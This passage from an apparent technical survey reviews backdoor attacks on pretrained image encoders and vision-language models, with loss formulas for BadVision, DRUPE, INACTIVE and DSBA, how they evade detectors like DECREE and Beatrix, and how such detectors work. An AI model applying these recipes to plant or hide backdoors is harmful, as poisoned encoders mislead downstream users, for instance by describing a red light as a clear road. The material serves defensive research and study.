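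*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures confusion between triggers directly, but in a different kind of attack. The attacker poisons the data a developer uses to fine-tune a vision-language model, without altering the image encoder, so that each trigger makes the model describe a different target. The paper reports how often an image containing a trigger produced the right target and how often it produced another trigger's target. The table gives these rates, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model.

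| Attack | Right target, with one trigger | Right target, with four | Another trigger's target, with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 93.00 | 27.93 | 69.43 |
| ReFool | 97.90 | 48.23 | 50.25 |
| Blended | 99.80 | 92.35 | 7.43 |
| VL-Trojan | 99.90 | 92.18 | 7.73 |
| MTAttack | 99.90 | 98.13 | 1.85 |

With SIG's four triggers, about 97% of marked pictures still produced one of the four targets, but the target matched the trigger barely more often than chance. The backdoor worked, but the model could not distinguish the triggers. An attack that works very well with one target can therefore be nearly useless for choosing among four. The coloured squares in the BadEncoder experiments are probably easy to distinguish, so their good results may not hold for fainter triggers.

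MTAttack reduces the confusion by optimizing all the triggers together so that pictures with the same trigger cluster tightly in the image encoder's output, far from ordinary pictures and from the other triggers' clusters. The clusters can be anywhere, because the model then learns from poisoned fine-tuning data which description goes with each one. A supplier who controls only the encoder cannot poison that data, and so must put each cluster where an honest user's classifier will already give the intended label, as BadEncoder does with reference inputs.

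*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) examined another kind of interference, where several attackers poison the same training data. Their triggers may coexist, overwrite each other or activate the wrong backdoor. The same could happen to an encoder if one dishonest supplier republishes a copy that another has already altered, but the BadEncoder and TransTroj experiments don't cover that case.

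No one has measured how many targets one encoder can support. The largest experiment described here used five, and its success rates had hardly begun to fall. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions has room for many more directions, so the practical limit is more likely to come from triggers that look too similar, or from the difficulty of preserving the embeddings of ordinary pictures as targets are added.

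### Vision-language models that share an encoder

Backdoors can also pass to tasks other than classification. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports that systems for detecting objects and for outlining individual objects inherited a backdoor from a pretrained vision model, and that fine-tuning the model may weaken the backdoor.

A single vision-language model can do many tasks because users can ask it anything about a picture. It typically has three parts: an image encoder, a language model that writes the answer, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. Both models' developers kept the encoder frozen during training.

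*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack on models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The attacker alters only the encoder and doesn't need to know which language model the developer will add or what users will ask.

A vision-language model is harder to attack than a classifier in one respect. A classifier might use an embedding of 512 numbers, while a vision-language model uses the encoder's more detailed internal output, which can contain over 40,000. A classifier gives the target label if the marked picture's embedding falls anywhere in the right region, but to get a convincing false description, the attacker also needs to copy details such as colours and background.

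### How BadVision alters the encoder

The attacker chooses a target picture instead of a target class and tries to make the encoder give nearly the same output for every marked picture as for the target. Liu and Zhang's target pictures include a painting that LLaVA describes as the Mona Lisa and, for MiniGPT-4, a cat on a rug.

In the first stage, as in TransTroj, the attacker freezes the encoder and optimizes a faint trigger that covers the whole picture. The trigger imitates a single target picture instead of an average of ten, and changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the trigger already moves pictures towards the target, the attacker can make smaller changes to the weights, which should harm normal performance less.

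In the second stage, the trigger e stays fixed and the attacker trains the copy f′. With p as the target picture and d as a decoy pattern, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[s\big(f'(x \oplus e), f(p)\big) + \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big) + \lambda_2\, s\big(f'(x \oplus d), f(x \oplus d)\big)\Big]$$

The first part moves marked pictures towards the target. The second preserves the encoder's output for ordinary pictures. In the third, the attacker repeatedly searches for a decoy pattern that does not resemble the real trigger but also makes f′ produce similar outputs for different pictures. Training then makes f′ respond to the decoy as the clean encoder would. This keeps the backdoor specific to the real trigger and is meant to defeat detectors that search for triggers.

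Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, were 1. The shadow dataset contained 5,000 photographs from the public PASCAL VOC collection, and the attacker made 30 passes over it for CLIP and 50 for EVA. On CLIP, Liu and Zhang raised the similarity between marked pictures and the target from 0.66 to 0.81 by optimizing the trigger without the decoy, and to 0.85 by also using the decoy.

### Success rates on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4

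Liu and Zhang tested the attack on 10,000 pictures from five datasets. They asked the model for a caption and counted the attack as successful if the caption contained the main concept of the target picture. The similarities in the table are averages over the five datasets.

| Measurement | CLIP encoder, LLaVA-1.5 | EVA encoder, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target picture with the clean encoder | 0.29 | 0.50 |
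| Similarity of marked pictures to the target after the attack | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of ordinary pictures to their original output | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 98% to 99% |

Their headline figure is a success rate above 99%, which is accurate as an average, although one dataset with MiniGPT-4 came in at 98%.

Liu and Zhang also adapted BadEncoder, using a white square as the trigger. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on EVA but only about 2% on CLIP, where it also ruined the encoder. LLaVA's caption score on ordinary pictures from COCO, a standard photo dataset, fell from 91.2 to 3.5. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP had too little capacity to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal abilities, but poor tuning of the attack might also explain the result. Jia and colleagues' attack on CLIP, which used very small training steps, caused no such damage.

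### The 77.6% error in visual understanding

A caption can mention the target and still get other things right, so Liu and Zhang also measured how much the models' performance fell on eight benchmarks. They report that LLaVA's scores on marked pictures fell by an average of 77.6% (the relative error). The table shows three of the benchmarks. The caption score measures overlap with captions that people wrote, VQAv2 tests answers to questions about pictures, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present.

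| Model | Benchmark | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder, no trigger | Backdoored encoder, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE, random objects | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | COCO captions | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | VQAv2 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | POPE, random objects | 83.0 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

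The 77.6% is hard to reconstruct. A simple average of the relative losses on LLaVA's eight benchmarks comes to about 86%, so Liu and Zhang must have calculated it differently. The same average for MiniGPT-4 is only about 45%. Its caption scores fell sharply, but its accuracy on questions hardly changed, partly because it was already low.

LLaVA's remaining 35% on VQAv2 overstates how much the model could still recognize. More than a third of the questions in the two question-answering benchmarks had two possible answers, and LLaVA got 54% of those right, close to guessing. On open-ended questions, its accuracy was 14.73%. The POPE score, by contrast, can understate what a model recognizes because it is an F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly answering "no". A model that always answers "no" scores zero, even though it is right about the absent objects. LLaVA's score of 1.2 probably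 means that it almost always answered "no".

On images without the trigger, LLaVA's scores fell by about 4 to 5 points on all three caption benchmarks, while its other scores fell by at most 0.6. A developer who compared the caption scores with published results might notice the drop.

### Whether other models inherit the backdoor

Liu and Zhang altered a CLIP encoder for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and then used the same encoder in the 13-billion-parameter version. The attack succeeded on 100% of marked pictures in both, with no further backdoor training for the larger model. Neither version described the target when shown unmarked pictures.

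Attacks that tamper with other parts of a vision-language model are harder to transfer between models. Liu and Zhang compared BadVision with ImgTrojan, which poisons the model's fine-tuning data. The attacker had to repeat that process for the larger LLaVA, and ImgTrojan's success rate fell from 86.3% to 65.7%.

The two LLaVA models are closely related, so they provide only a narrow test of whether models inherit the backdoor. MiniGPT-4 does not broaden the test, because it uses a different encoder, which Liu and Zhang backdoored separately. They also appear to have put the altered CLIP encoder into finished LLaVA models instead of training new ones on it. A new model that keeps the encoder frozen should inherit the backdoor too, because it would learn during training to describe pictures like the target correctly and would then give the same description for marked pictures.

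The trigger also has to survive until it reaches the encoder. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their faint pattern may not survive the changes pictures undergo as they spread online. They tested only one target picture per encoder, so it is unclear whether several faint triggers could each produce a different description.

### How a false description differs from a wrong label

Unlike a classifier, which can only choose from its list of classes, a vision-language model can describe almost anything. An attacker can therefore use one trigger and one target picture to affect captions, answers to questions and decisions based on them.

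The false description can also stay consistent through a conversation. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA is given an image of a street with a red van and other cars stopped at a red light. The user asks whether it is all right to keep driving at the same speed. With a clean encoder, the model answers no and mentions the light. With the trigger, it answers yes and describes a tree-lined road. When asked about turning left, it answers that the road is clear. The language model produced these answers by reasoning normally about the wrong picture, and the attacker did not write them.

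That gives the attacker less control over the wording than some other attacks do. In their MTAttack experiments, Wang and colleagues made a vision-language model output website links because they controlled some of its fine-tuning text. BadVision's attacker controls what the model appears to see, but the answer still depends on the question. For example, the model can still correctly answer whether the picture contains an elephant if neither the real picture nor the target contains one.

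Liu and Zhang also built an untargeted version of BadVision, which pushes marked pictures away from their original embeddings but not toward any particular target. The attack took two hours and lowered LLaVA's scores almost to zero on five benchmarks. The answers were often nonsense, such as "The word or phrase" in reply to a question about traffic lights. A user would notice that something was wrong, whereas a fluent description of an empty road is much harder to catch, especially if nobody looks at the original picture.

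## Making the tampering harder to notice

A BadEncoder backdoor leaves three traces. The white square is visible to people, the embeddings of pictures containing it form a tight cluster, and that cluster lies far from the embeddings of ordinary pictures. Later attacks try to remove one or more of these traces.

Tao, Wang and colleagues measured the second and third traces on an encoder they had altered with BadEncoder (*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, 2024). Pairs of marked pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for pairs of ordinary ones. The distance between the marked and ordinary sets was more than 14 times the distance between two random samples of ordinary pictures.

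The embeddings of marked pictures cluster together because BadEncoder's trigger term pulls them all towards the embedding of the same reference input. They lie far from the embeddings of clean pictures partly because they contain a few unusually large numbers. BadEncoder's loss doesn't prevent this because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector.

Two detectors use these traces. DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different pictures similar, and Beatrix checks incoming pictures for abnormal embeddings. In Tao and colleagues' tests, DECREE flagged all ten BadEncoder models and none of the ten clean ones. Beatrix correctly sorted about 97% of 2,000 pictures, half of which were marked.

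### The distance between two sets of embeddings

Tao and colleagues developed DRUPE, an attack that targets the cluster and the distance but keeps the visible patch. It reduces the Wasserstein distance. In one dimension, this measures how far apart two sets of values are when both are sorted and their values are paired in order, starting with the smallest.

Suppose three clean pictures have the values 0, 1 and 2, and three marked ones all have the value 5. Paired in order, they differ by 5, 4 and 3, an average of 4. If the marked pictures instead have the values 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, every pair differs by 0.5. DRUPE squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 4.08 for the first set and 0.5 for the second.

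Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where finding the best pairing is much harder. DRUPE therefore picks S random directions, projects all the embeddings onto each one and compares the resulting one-dimensional values:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_{k,i} - m_{k,i}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Here c and m are the sorted projections of n clean and n marked pictures in direction k.

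Squeezing all the embeddings together would reduce d. If every value in the first example were ten times smaller, d would fall from 4.08 to 0.41, but the marked pictures would stand out just as clearly. DRUPE therefore divides d by σ, the standard deviation of the clean embeddings, to get a relative distance. In the first example, the clean values 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the relative distance is 5.0 before and after the squeeze. With the marked pictures at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the relative distance is 0.61.

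### How DRUPE still reaches the target class

A classifier assigns the target class to a whole region of embeddings, so marked pictures don't all need the same embedding. Suppose the three clean pictures in the example show the target class and the classifier gives that label to every value above −1. Marked pictures at 5, 5 and 5 get the target label, and so do marked pictures at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, but only the second set looks ordinary.

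The attacker doesn't know where the target region lies, because that depends on the user's classifier. DRUPE estimates it from a few reference inputs, usually three. The attacker makes 50 randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each one and pulls each marked picture towards the nearest copy. The full loss is

$$L = \beta\frac{d}{\sigma} - S_{\text{anchor}} + S_{\text{spread}} + \alpha S_{\text{marked}} - S_{\text{target}} - S_{\text{clean}}$$

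where each S is an average cosine similarity, and the attack adjusts the weights α and β during training.

| Term | What it compares | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| S_anchor | Each reference copy on the altered and clean encoders | Keeps the copies near their original embeddings |
| S_spread | Copies of different reference inputs | Pushes them apart |
| S_marked | Pairs of marked pictures | Pushes them apart |
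| S_target | Each marked picture and its nearest reference copy | Pulls them together |
| S_clean | Each ordinary picture on the altered and clean encoders | Preserves normal behaviour |

Some of these goals conflict. The marked pictures have to look ordinary while staying in the target region. If they matched the whole clean distribution exactly, they would scatter among all the classes and the attack would fail.

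### DRUPE's results

Tao and colleagues tested DRUPE on SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR10, STL10 and ImageNet, each with three downstream tasks. They also adapted an older attack called WB, which reduces the distance but does not address the cluster. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of encoder and task.

| Measurement | BadEncoder | WB | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 99.01 | 95.44 | 97.65 |
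| Clean accuracy (%) | 81.31 | 80.20 | 80.52 |
| Similarity between marked pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between ordinary pictures | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Relative distance, d/σ | 12.27 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

The clean encoders averaged 76.18%, so all three attacks appear to improve accuracy. The rise comes from SVHN, as it did in Jia and colleagues' experiments. On the other tasks, DRUPE lowered accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

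An attacker has to hide both traces, as the results for WB show. Beatrix did little better than guessing on WB's marked pictures, but DECREE still detected all ten encoders. With DRUPE, Beatrix's accuracy was again about 50%, and DECREE detected none of the ten encoders.

DRUPE also seems to depend less on which reference image the attacker chooses. Most choices gave success rates above 96%, and three deliberately unusual images still gave nearly 70%.

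Hiding the backdoor hurt performance more on CLIP. With a zero-shot classifier on STL10 and "truck" as the target class, DRUPE succeeded 91.37% of the time, compared with 99.53% for BadEncoder. Clean accuracy was 90.26%, about two points below BadEncoder's. In this experiment, the attack moved marked pictures towards the text encoder's vector for the target sentence. This suggests that an attacker who wants to fool a zero-shot classifier needs only the name of the target class, not a picture of it.

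Tao and colleagues considered a defender who knows how DRUPE works. Marked pictures that end up near the same reference input may still resemble each other, so DECREE could succeed if all its test pictures fell into one such group. With three reference inputs and 15 test pictures, they put the chance at (1/3)¹⁴, or about 2 in 10 million. But DECREE caught nine of ten DRUPE encoders when 80% of its pictures came from one group and the rest were random. The chance rises to about 1 in 11,000 if 13 of the 15 pictures are enough, or 1 in 1,200 if 12 are. A defender could then try many random sets, but each needs its own search, and more searches mean more false alarms.

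### Why ordinary invisible triggers fail

DRUPE's patch is as visible as BadEncoder's. Replacing it with the kind of faint trigger that works on ordinary classifiers is not straightforward.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several of these triggers with BadEncoder's training method. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, averaged a success rate of only 10.93% over six combinations of encoder and task. Two Instagram-style colour filters averaged 25.90% and 21.46%, though one reached 72.95% on traffic signs with an STL10 encoder.

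Contrastive learning reportedly teaches an encoder to ignore the random alterations used in training, such as changes of colour, so the encoder responds little to a trigger that looks like one of them.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if an encoder gives every augmented version of a picture the same embedding, a trigger that is itself one of those augmentations cannot change the embedding. This is true almost by definition, but it does not rule out planting the backdoor, because the attacker retrains the encoder, which may then stop ignoring that augmentation. The experiments are better evidence that planting the backdoor is difficult in practice.

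### How INACTIVE learns its trigger

Zhang and colleagues' attack, INACTIVE, uses a small image-to-image network called an injector. The injector takes a picture and returns a slightly altered copy, so the change differs from one picture to the next. The attacker alternates between training the injector and training the encoder.

Let x′ be the injector's version of picture x, and let x̃ be a version with the random alterations used in contrastive learning. The injector minimizes

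$$L_{\text{injector}} = L_{\text{stealth}} + \alpha L_{\text{colour}} + \beta L_0$$

L₀ is BadEncoder's trigger term. The colour term compares hue, saturation, value and lightness (H, S, V and L), and falls as the trigger becomes less like an ordinary alteration:

$$L_{\text{colour}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{q \in \{H,S,V,L\}} \lVert q(x') - q(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2$$

The stealth term keeps the marked picture close to the original:

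$$L_{\text{stealth}} = \sum_{x \in D}\big[10\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x) + W(x',x) - 0.025\,\mathrm{PSNR}(x',x) - \mathrm{SSIM}(x',x)\big]$$

W is a Wasserstein distance between the two pictures' features. The other three are standard image-similarity scores:

- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- LPIPS compares the pictures' features in a neural network, and equals 0 for identical pictures.
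- PSNR measures the average squared change in pixel values, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. Higher values mean smaller changes.

The encoder minimizes BadEncoder's original three-term loss, with the injector's pictures in place of those with the white square.

INACTIVE's success rate on encoders trained on CIFAR10 and STL10 averaged 99.09% over six combinations. Removing the colour term lowered the rate on CIFAR10 pictures from 99.58% to 67.84%.

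Average clean accuracy was 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for the clean encoders, but gains on SVHN again offset some losses on other tasks. With the CIFAR10 encoder, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on STL10 and 2.7 on traffic signs. BadEncoder caused no loss on either task in Jia and colleagues' tests.

The attack also worked on larger encoders. Its success rate averaged 98.66% over three tasks with Google's ImageNet encoder and reached 99.95% on SVHN with CLIP. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 99.62% for encoders trained with four other methods. One of those tampered encoders classified only 28.99% of ordinary traffic signs correctly, but they list no clean accuracy for the untampered versions, so it is unclear whether the tampering lowered it.

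### How visible the changes are

With CIFAR10-trained encoders, INACTIVE averaged 0.963 for SSIM, 35.9 decibels for PSNR and 0.009 for LPIPS. The patch scored 0.836, 14.1 and 0.077. A PSNR of 35.9 means that each pixel value typically changes by about 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Zhang and colleagues also asked five trained participants to sort ordinary and marked ImageNet pictures. The participants were wrong 49.5% of the time with INACTIVE, about the rate expected from guessing, and 6.4% of the time with the patch. Five people are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slight colour changes can still reveal that a picture is marked.

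### GhostEncoder and DSBA

GhostEncoder also uses a different trigger for each picture, created with steganography, which hides information in an image without visibly changing it. In their DSBA paper, Wang and colleagues tested GhostEncoder on nine combinations of encoder and task. Its success rate ranged from 34.83% to 80.17%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 6.2 points.

Those figures come from a competitor and may be too low. Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier version of INACTIVE, under the name IMPERATIVE, and found an average success rate of about 80% on the six combinations where Zhang and colleagues report 99%.

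Wang and colleagues' own attack, DSBA, tries to remove all three traces. It has two parts, which the attacker trains in turn. The inner part is a generator that produces a trigger δ for each picture. Its loss has three terms:

- The effectiveness term should pull the marked picture's embedding towards the target and keep the trigger stable under small changes to the picture. (The signs in the printed formula would do the opposite, presumably by mistake.)
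- The visual term, α(1 − SSIM) + β‖δ‖², penalizes visible changes.
- The constraint term penalizes pixel changes above 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and also rough or complicated patterns.

The outer part is the encoder. Its first term resembles the loss in TransTroj's second stage, pulling marked pictures towards the average embedding of three to five reference inputs while preserving ordinary embeddings. Its second is meant to keep the marked pictures looking natural. The third makes the marked embeddings statistically similar to clean ones:

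$$L_{\text{dist}} = \lambda_1 D_{JS}(P_c \,\|\, P_m) + \lambda_2\big[\lVert \mu_c - \mu_m \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_c - \sigma_m \rVert^2\big]$$

P, μ and σ are the distribution, mean and spread of the clean (c) and marked (m) embeddings. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

The second term in the encoder's loss compares pictures using a separate network, so changing the encoder's weights cannot affect it. Yet Wang and colleagues report that SSIM fell from 0.99 to 0.51 when they removed the term. Their code may also apply it to the generator, but the published procedure does not.

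DSBA achieved success rates of 93.14% to 99.67% on SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR10, STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Training took about ten hours on one high-end processor, twice as long as for BadEncoder. The table compares the attacks, using figures from the group behind each one except in GhostEncoder's case.

| Attack | Average success rate (%) | Largest fall in clean accuracy (points) | Average SSIM | Average PSNR |
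|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUPE | 97.65 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 14.2 |
| INACTIVE | 99.09 | 2.7 | 0.98 | 41.1 |
| GhostEncoder, tested by Wang and colleagues | 55.5 | 6.2 | not listed | not listed |
| DSBA | 96.02 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 33.2 |

(DRUPE's image scores are Zhang and colleagues' measurements of the patch.)

Wang and colleagues present DSBA as stealthier and more effective than INACTIVE. The results each group reported don't support this, although the two groups used different encoders and settings. DSBA's headline PSNR of 36.8 is higher than most of the scores in its supplement. In the default experiment, with a CIFAR10 encoder and STL10 pictures, PSNR was 23.2. The generator must have exceeded its limit of 8 on some pictures, because PSNR would have been at least 30 if no pixel had changed by more than that.

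### Compression and physical triggers

Websites often compress pictures as JPEGs, which discards fine detail and could damage a faint trigger. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on STL10, INACTIVE kept a high success rate "in most cases" when they compressed pictures or added noise. Under one kind of noise, the rate stayed near 100%, while the rate for a version without the colour term dropped to between 12% and 61%. Making the trigger unlike ordinary alterations therefore also seems to help it survive later damage.

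Wang and colleagues list resistance to cropping and colour changes as a goal for DSBA, but they report no tests of this or of resistance to compression. The generator tends to produce smooth patterns, which may help because compression affects them less. DRUPE's solid patch should also be hard to erase.

The bigger drawback of a per-picture trigger is that it cannot go on a sticker, and neither can the separate noise in Lei and colleagues' attack. The attacker has to alter each file between the camera and the encoder. That is easy for someone who uploads their own pictures to a website, but not for someone who wants to fool a passing car's camera. DRUPE's patch is more practical for fooling the car's camera, although people can see it. Neither group tested a printed trigger.

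### The choice of detectors

All three groups found that their attacks evaded Beatrix, DECREE and Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished classifier for an unusually small trigger.

| Detector | DRUPE | INACTIVE | DSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix, accuracy (50% is guessing) | 50% to 52% | about 48% | below 50% |
| DECREE | Missed all ten encoders | Missed all six | Missed the encoders tested |
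| Neural Cleanse, score (above 2 is suspicious) | 1.84 | 0.88 to 1.61 | below 2 |
| Others the attack evaded | A variant of DECREE that also measures distance; PatchCleanser | ASSET, STRIP, Grad-CAM | STRIP, Grad-CAM |

Researchers choose which detectors to test their own attacks against, and the reported evasion results are less impressive than they look. DECREE and Neural Cleanse search for small patterns, while INACTIVE and DSBA change the whole image. DRUPE removes the traces that DECREE and Beatrix measure. Its Neural Cleanse score comes from a single classifier and is only just below the threshold.

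INACTIVE probably still leaves a trace in the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between marked and clean embeddings during training, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. The statistic rose from 12.8 after 10 passes to 19.0 after 100, while the difference between the marked pictures and the reference input fell almost to zero. The marked pictures thus form a cluster far from the clean ones, the same pattern that made BadEncoder detectable. It is unclear why Beatrix didn't detect this cluster, and a detector that measures these differences directly might do better.

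Detectors that were not part of an attack's original evaluation can give different results. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that one such detector caught DRUPE 60% of the time. None of the three attacks is designed to survive retraining of the whole encoder, unlike dormant backdoors, which become active only after fine-tuning. When Tao and colleagues retrained every layer of a DRUPE encoder on STL10, the attack's success rate fell from 96.72% to 48.55%.

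## Inspecting an encoder before using it

A user who has downloaded an encoder can examine its weights for a backdoor before building anything on it. The user doesn't know the trigger, so most detectors search for a pattern that would act as one, a technique called trigger inversion. Researchers first developed it for ordinary classifiers, where the search can go through the classes one at a time, but an encoder has no classes.

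### Searching a classifier class by class

Neural Cleanse takes each class of a classifier in turn and looks for a small patch that makes pictures of the other classes come out as that class. A picture x with the patch becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where p is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a value for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and 1 replaces it completely. The search pushes marked pictures towards the class while keeping the mask small. The attacker's target class should need an unusually small mask, because the backdoor already ties a small pattern to it.

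To decide what counts as unusual, the detector compares the classes with one another. If aᵢ is the mask size for class i, its anomaly score is

$$\frac{|a_i - \mathrm{median}(a)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}\big(|a - \mathrm{median}(a)|\big)}$$

and a score above 2 for an unusually small mask raises the alarm. Suppose a classifier has seven classes that need masks of 30, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 90 and the median distance from it is 20, so the first class scores 60/29.65, or 2.02. If that class had needed 40 pixels, it would have scored 1.69 and the classifier would have passed, even though 40 is less than half the median.

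Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on their BadEncoder models. The scores ranged from 1.25 to 1.94, so the tool flagged none of the classifiers.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that whether a scanner flags a classifier built on a backdoored encoder depends on the classifier's task. They built classifiers for SVHN, STL10 and GTSRB on an encoder with a backdoor aimed at the digit "one" in SVHN. Neural Cleanse gave the SVHN classifier a score of 2.18, just enough for an alarm, but gave the STL10 and GTSRB classifiers only 1.23 and 1.49. ABS, an older scanner that stimulates individual neurons, also flagged only the SVHN classifier. In a separate timing test with the same target, Neural Cleanse missed only one of the backdoored encoders, so when the defender has the right task, it seems to work better than Jia and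 colleagues' scores suggest.

The low scores on the other two tasks are a little surprising, because a trigger should still push pictures towards one class in a task it was not made for. Either the pictures with the trigger split between classes, or the other classes were also easy to reach. Someone vetting an encoder for many users would have to guess which task the attacker was targeting and get labelled pictures for it.

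### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

MNTD does not require searching for a trigger. The defender trains many clean and many backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. In Jia and colleagues' tests, MNTD's accuracy was 0.50 on downstream classifiers and 0.52 on encoders, about the same as random guessing.

Training a detector on example encoders also takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues say it requires 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders, and that producing one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning can take 48 hours. At that rate, the backdoored half would take about 11 years on one machine. Adding a backdoor to a finished encoder is faster, but the defender would still need thousands of examples that resemble the unknown attack.

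### How DECREE searches without classes

BadEncoder makes an encoder map images containing the trigger to a tight cluster of embeddings. DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, relies on this cluster. In a clean encoder, adding the trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR10 pictures raised the average similarity of their embeddings only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE therefore looks for a small pattern that makes different pictures embed alike, wherever in the embedding space they end up. The search goes as follows:

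1. The user collects some unlabelled pictures. Feng and colleagues used 1,000, but 50 gave almost the same result.
2. The software starts with a random mask and pattern and applies them to a batch of pictures.
3. It runs the marked pictures through the encoder f and calculates the average cosine similarity over all pairs.
4. It adjusts the mask and pattern many times to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
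5. It divides the size of the final mask by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

With N pictures in a batch, step 4 solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s\big(f(x'_i),\, f(x'_j)\big) > 0.99$$

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and s is cosine similarity. (The published formula for applying the pattern reverses the mask, so that 1 means "keep the pixel". Minimizing the mask would then reward covering the whole picture, so this is presumably a slip.)

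The final division makes the score comparable across image sizes. A mask that replaces every pixel scores 1, and one that replaces a tenth of them scores 0.1.

DECREE scanned an encoder in 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 2 to 10 minutes, after more than an hour of training a classifier for them to scan. DECREE also worked when Feng and colleagues used images from a different dataset than the one the encoder was trained on, which matters because few suppliers share their training data.

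### The 10-by-10 square and the threshold

BadEncoder's default trigger covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, or 9.8% of the area, just under DECREE's threshold of 10%. If the search had to recover the whole trigger, an attacker could evade detection by adding one row and one column of pixels, since an 11-by-11 square covers 11.8%.

In practice, the encoder reacts to part of the square, so the search finds something smaller than the whole square. The table shows average scores for CIFAR10 encoders with white squares of different sizes.

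| Trigger | Share of the image | DECREE's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 7 by 7 | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| 10 by 10 | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| 12 by 12 | 14.1% | 0.044 |
| 14 by 14 | 19.1% | 0.049 |

Even a square covering almost a fifth of the picture scores only half the threshold. A solid patch would probably have to be much larger to escape detection, and people would notice it.

On larger encoders, the search finds a pattern bigger than the real trigger. Feng and colleagues used a 24-by-24 square on 224-by-224 images, or 1.1% of the area, but the recovered patterns they give as examples have scores of about 0.05. A recovered pattern is evidence that a shortcut exists, but it may not look much like the attacker's trigger.

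The 0.1 threshold leaves less margin for clean encoders than for backdoored ones. A clean ImageNet encoder scored 0.111 and a clean CIFAR10 ResNet-34 scored 0.118, so a slightly unusual clean encoder could score below 0.1 and be mistaken for a backdoored one. A user can reduce this risk by scanning a trusted encoder with the same architecture and comparing the scores.

### DECREE's errors on 444 encoders

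Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It wrongly flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones, an accuracy of 98.9%. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose attackers had poisoned the training data with captions containing the word "one". Captions vary in wording, so the marked pictures probably formed a looser cluster than when every picture is matched to the same reference image.

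The sample favoured the detector. For attacks aimed at an image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues' reproduction of BadEncoder on ImageNet-100 succeeded 84.1% of the time, so it would have been excluded. The 333 backdoored encoders also came from only a few attack recipes, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than one might expect from their number.

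Two false alarms in 111 is a low rate, but if backdoors are rare, most alarms could still be false. Suppose a hub has 1,000 encoders, one of which has a backdoor that DECREE can detect. Scanning them all would flag that one and about 18 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate an encoder, but weak grounds for accusing its supplier.

### An attacker who knows about DECREE

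To test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works, Feng and colleagues added a term to BadEncoder's loss that pushes marked pictures apart. The weight α sets the strength of this term. The figures are averages over ten encoders per setting, with STL10 as the downstream task.

| α | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | DECREE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.22 | 99.73 | 0.056 |
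| 0.5 | 72.95 | 93.60 | 0.084 |
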